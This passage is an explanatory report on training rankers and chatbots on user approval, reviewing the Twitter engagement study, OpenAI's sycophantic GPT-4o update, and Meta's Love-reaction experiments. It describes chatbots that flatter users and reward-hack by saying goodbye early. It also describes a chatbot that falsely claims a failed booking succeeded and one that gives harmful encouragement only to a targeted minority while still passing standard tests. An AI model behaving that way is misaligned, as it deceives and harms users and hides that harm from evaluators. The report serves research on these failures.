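A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot easily distinguish the second row from the third. In both cases engagement has roughly doubled, but welfare has doubled in one and nearly vanished in the other. If the platform goes slightly further in the wrong direction, its most engaged users suddenly quit. This can happen even if users' welfare is the platform's only goal, because it infers welfare from what they do.

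Engagement and welfare can also rise together up to a point. Suppose content that is harder to stop viewing is also more enjoyable, so that $v = 2 + p$. Welfare then peaks when people view about 12 items per visit, but engagement peaks at nearly 30 items, where welfare has fallen back to zero.

The model explains how these patterns could arise but doesn't show how common they are. It also assumes that the reflective side correctly predicts the average value of a visit, so it describes impulse better than flattery or hidden errors, which can mislead the reflective side too.

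### Choices compared with a designer's guess

Someone who rejects the first premise needs another way to decide what serves people. In the quarrel example, the friend might be abusive, and the person asking knows far more about that than any designer. Han and colleagues make a similar argument for training on users' reactions.

There is some evidence that users' reactions reflect more than a passing mood. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, those whose first-day rate of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week. But returning is also a choice, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to react and to return.

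Users' choices are the best guide to their interests when users can judge the results and have thought about them. A programmer who accepts a code suggestion and runs it has good evidence of whether it works, while a customer who has just heard a false claim about a television lacks good evidence about the television. Where clicks are a poor guide, researchers can ask people what they want to see instead of relying on a designer's opinion.

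### What Twitter promoted and what its users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people about their own Twitter timelines. The site's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking at a tweet. Users could instead choose a timeline of tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first.

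The researchers preregistered the study and recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

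The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more hostility toward readers' political opponents and made readers feel worse about them. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline, but the algorithm selected political tweets that people said they wanted less.

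The gap is modest, and people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so this is evidence of a problem with political content rather than of a feed that people generally dislike. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered only one moment for each timeline. What people say they want may also differ from what is good for them. But the comparison holds constant whom each person followed, so their choice of accounts cannot explain the result.

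### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

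Giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings can favor flattery even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose an honest reply scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 2 and 4. If the ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 2.8 to 2.2. If they have 30%, the flattering reply wins by 2.6 to 2.4. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights.

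OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were a poor check on a model that had learned to win users' approval.

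OpenAI started restoring the previous version three days after finishing the rollout. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests looked favorable. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was changing how it used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The case isn't a controlled test of thumbs ratings, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

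Han and colleagues' study of Love reactions provides a cleaner comparison. They trained three versions of Meta's chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and varying the weight on predicted Love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
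|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is from 1 reaction per thousand replies to about 1.28. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes on every turn. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

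Nie and colleagues, the second team at Meta, found related problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users rarely rated clarifying questions but did rate the final answer, so a model trained on the ratings favored long answers over clarifying questions. Ratings also reflected how the user felt about earlier replies. Some kinds of conversation got far more positive ratings than others, so the model could predict a rating from the topic instead of the quality of the reply.

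### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested more harmful possibilities with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on the good and bad ratings.

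In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give the chatbot a bad rating if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that it had made the booking. In another setting, people described a temptation such as drug use or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from information it had about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This version scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

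Williams and colleagues told their simulated users to reward certain harmful replies, and some of the settings were unrealistic, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do but not how often real people give it. The 2% result makes the experiment more relevant, though, because the harm doesn't depend on most people giving bad feedback. The researchers found similar behavior when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

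### Ratings of one reply and comparisons of two

Much of this evidence doesn't come from selections.

| Study | Feedback | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement used by Twitter; survey answers | One tweet at a time |
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality ratings | One reply or conversation |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Thumbs | One conversation |
| OpenAI | Thumbs used as a reward | One reply |
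| Han and colleagues | Love reactions | One reply |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs | One reply or short conversation |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated choices | Two conversations |

A rating reflects both the quality of a reply and everything else about the situation. When someone compares two replies in the same conversation, whatever affects both equally cancels out, including the effects of topic and earlier mood that Nie and colleagues describe. Comparisons may also reduce the reward for saying goodbye, since people rarely want a conversation to end early when they see the alternative.

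Users comparing two replies can still be drawn to the one that flatters them, and the comparison doesn't reveal whether a claim is false. In the shopping experiment, simulated customers compared two conversations at a time and still chose the more misleading ones.

### Better evidence of what serves people

One remedy is to ask users to judge a conversation after the outcome is known. Before the simulated customers chose between conversations, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase. The simulation didn't use the chatbot's claims, so raising false hopes no longer helped the chatbot. Satisfaction and the true value of purchases then rose together. The method also improved results for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and both measures rose in a study with human participants.

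Delayed judgment works well when the outcome is clear, such as whether a television has a certain feature. Predicting whether a friendship will survive is much harder. Developers could instead count how many people come back. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, people decide reflectively whether to visit, so return visits are better evidence of welfare than long sessions. But Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI that flattered them. Counting return visits may therefore reduce the influence of impulse but still reward flattery.

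Researchers can use surveys to collect users' considered judgments without waiting for an outcome. Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's algorithm, this reduced anger and hostility and increased happiness, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets less hostile to opponents, they greatly reduced that hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Both tests used a small pool of tweets, half of which had come from the engagement algorithm. Survey responses are also rare compared with clicks.

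Developers can combine users' approval with other rewards, as both Meta and OpenAI did. At Meta, the smaller weight on Love reactions preserved most of the helpfulness score, while the larger weight reduced it much more. OpenAI's experience shows that adding a new signal can easily upset the balance among rewards. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training on Love reactions only while helpfulness stays above a set level, so that more Love reactions can't offset a large loss in helpfulness.

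Expert raters can look for problems that users miss. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong before release, though they didn't identify it as sycophancy. *Who's in Charge?* reports a test of a reward model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers used it to choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Using the model didn't reduce such answers, though it didn't make them much more common either. Expert standards seem safer than user approval here, but they didn't solve the problem.

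Raters also need the right instructions. Nie and colleagues asked their annotators which replies were more engaging, since engagement was the team's goal. Yet too much training on the annotators' preferences lowered engagement. The reward model scored one new version higher 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but in a live test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, was 2.9% lower. The team then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. This limits overoptimization but doesn't show whether engagement is good for users.

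Williams and colleagues tried two ways of adding expert standards to users' feedback. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using a language model to remove harmful examples worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying but led it to discourage people from booking, which was harder to detect.

### Rankers, generators and the range of harm

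Rankers and generators can fail in the same way, by learning to give people what they choose or approve of instead of what serves them. The available studies don't show which does more harm, since none trains a ranker and a generator on the same feedback and measures how each affects users' welfare.

Generation is likely to widen the range of possible harm. If C is the most flattering of our four replies, a ranker can only put it first, whereas a generator can write a more flattering one tailored to the details of the quarrel. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform that selects from a vast supply of content to a host who can engineer chips to maximize how many the guest eats. Their comparison concerns ranking, but it fits a language model even better because the model can make the content itself.

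A feed can also affect what people write. If angry tweets get more attention, authors have a reason to write more of them. Milli and colleagues warn that their comparison misses this effect, because the effect would also change the chronological timeline. The range of harm a ranker can cause can therefore grow, but usually only through other people's actions.

Personalization makes the difference larger. A ranking service can use a person's history to predict what they are likely to click, but the therapy chatbot wrote different advice for people whose descriptions differed only in character traits. Feedback from paid annotators gives a model less opportunity to tailor its answers, because it usually has no information about the annotator who will judge them.

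Generating a new reply can also help when every available one takes the person's side. A language model can write a reply that sympathizes with the person but also points out that the friend may deserve an apology, provided the reward favors such replies.

Checking what a chatbot has learned from its users is harder than checking a ranking algorithm. The Twitter audit could compare the algorithm with the chronological timeline, but a chatbot has no neutral reply to use as a baseline. An average over all users can also hide harm to a few, so testers would need to try the same request with many kinds of users, including those whose approval is easiest to win with bad advice.
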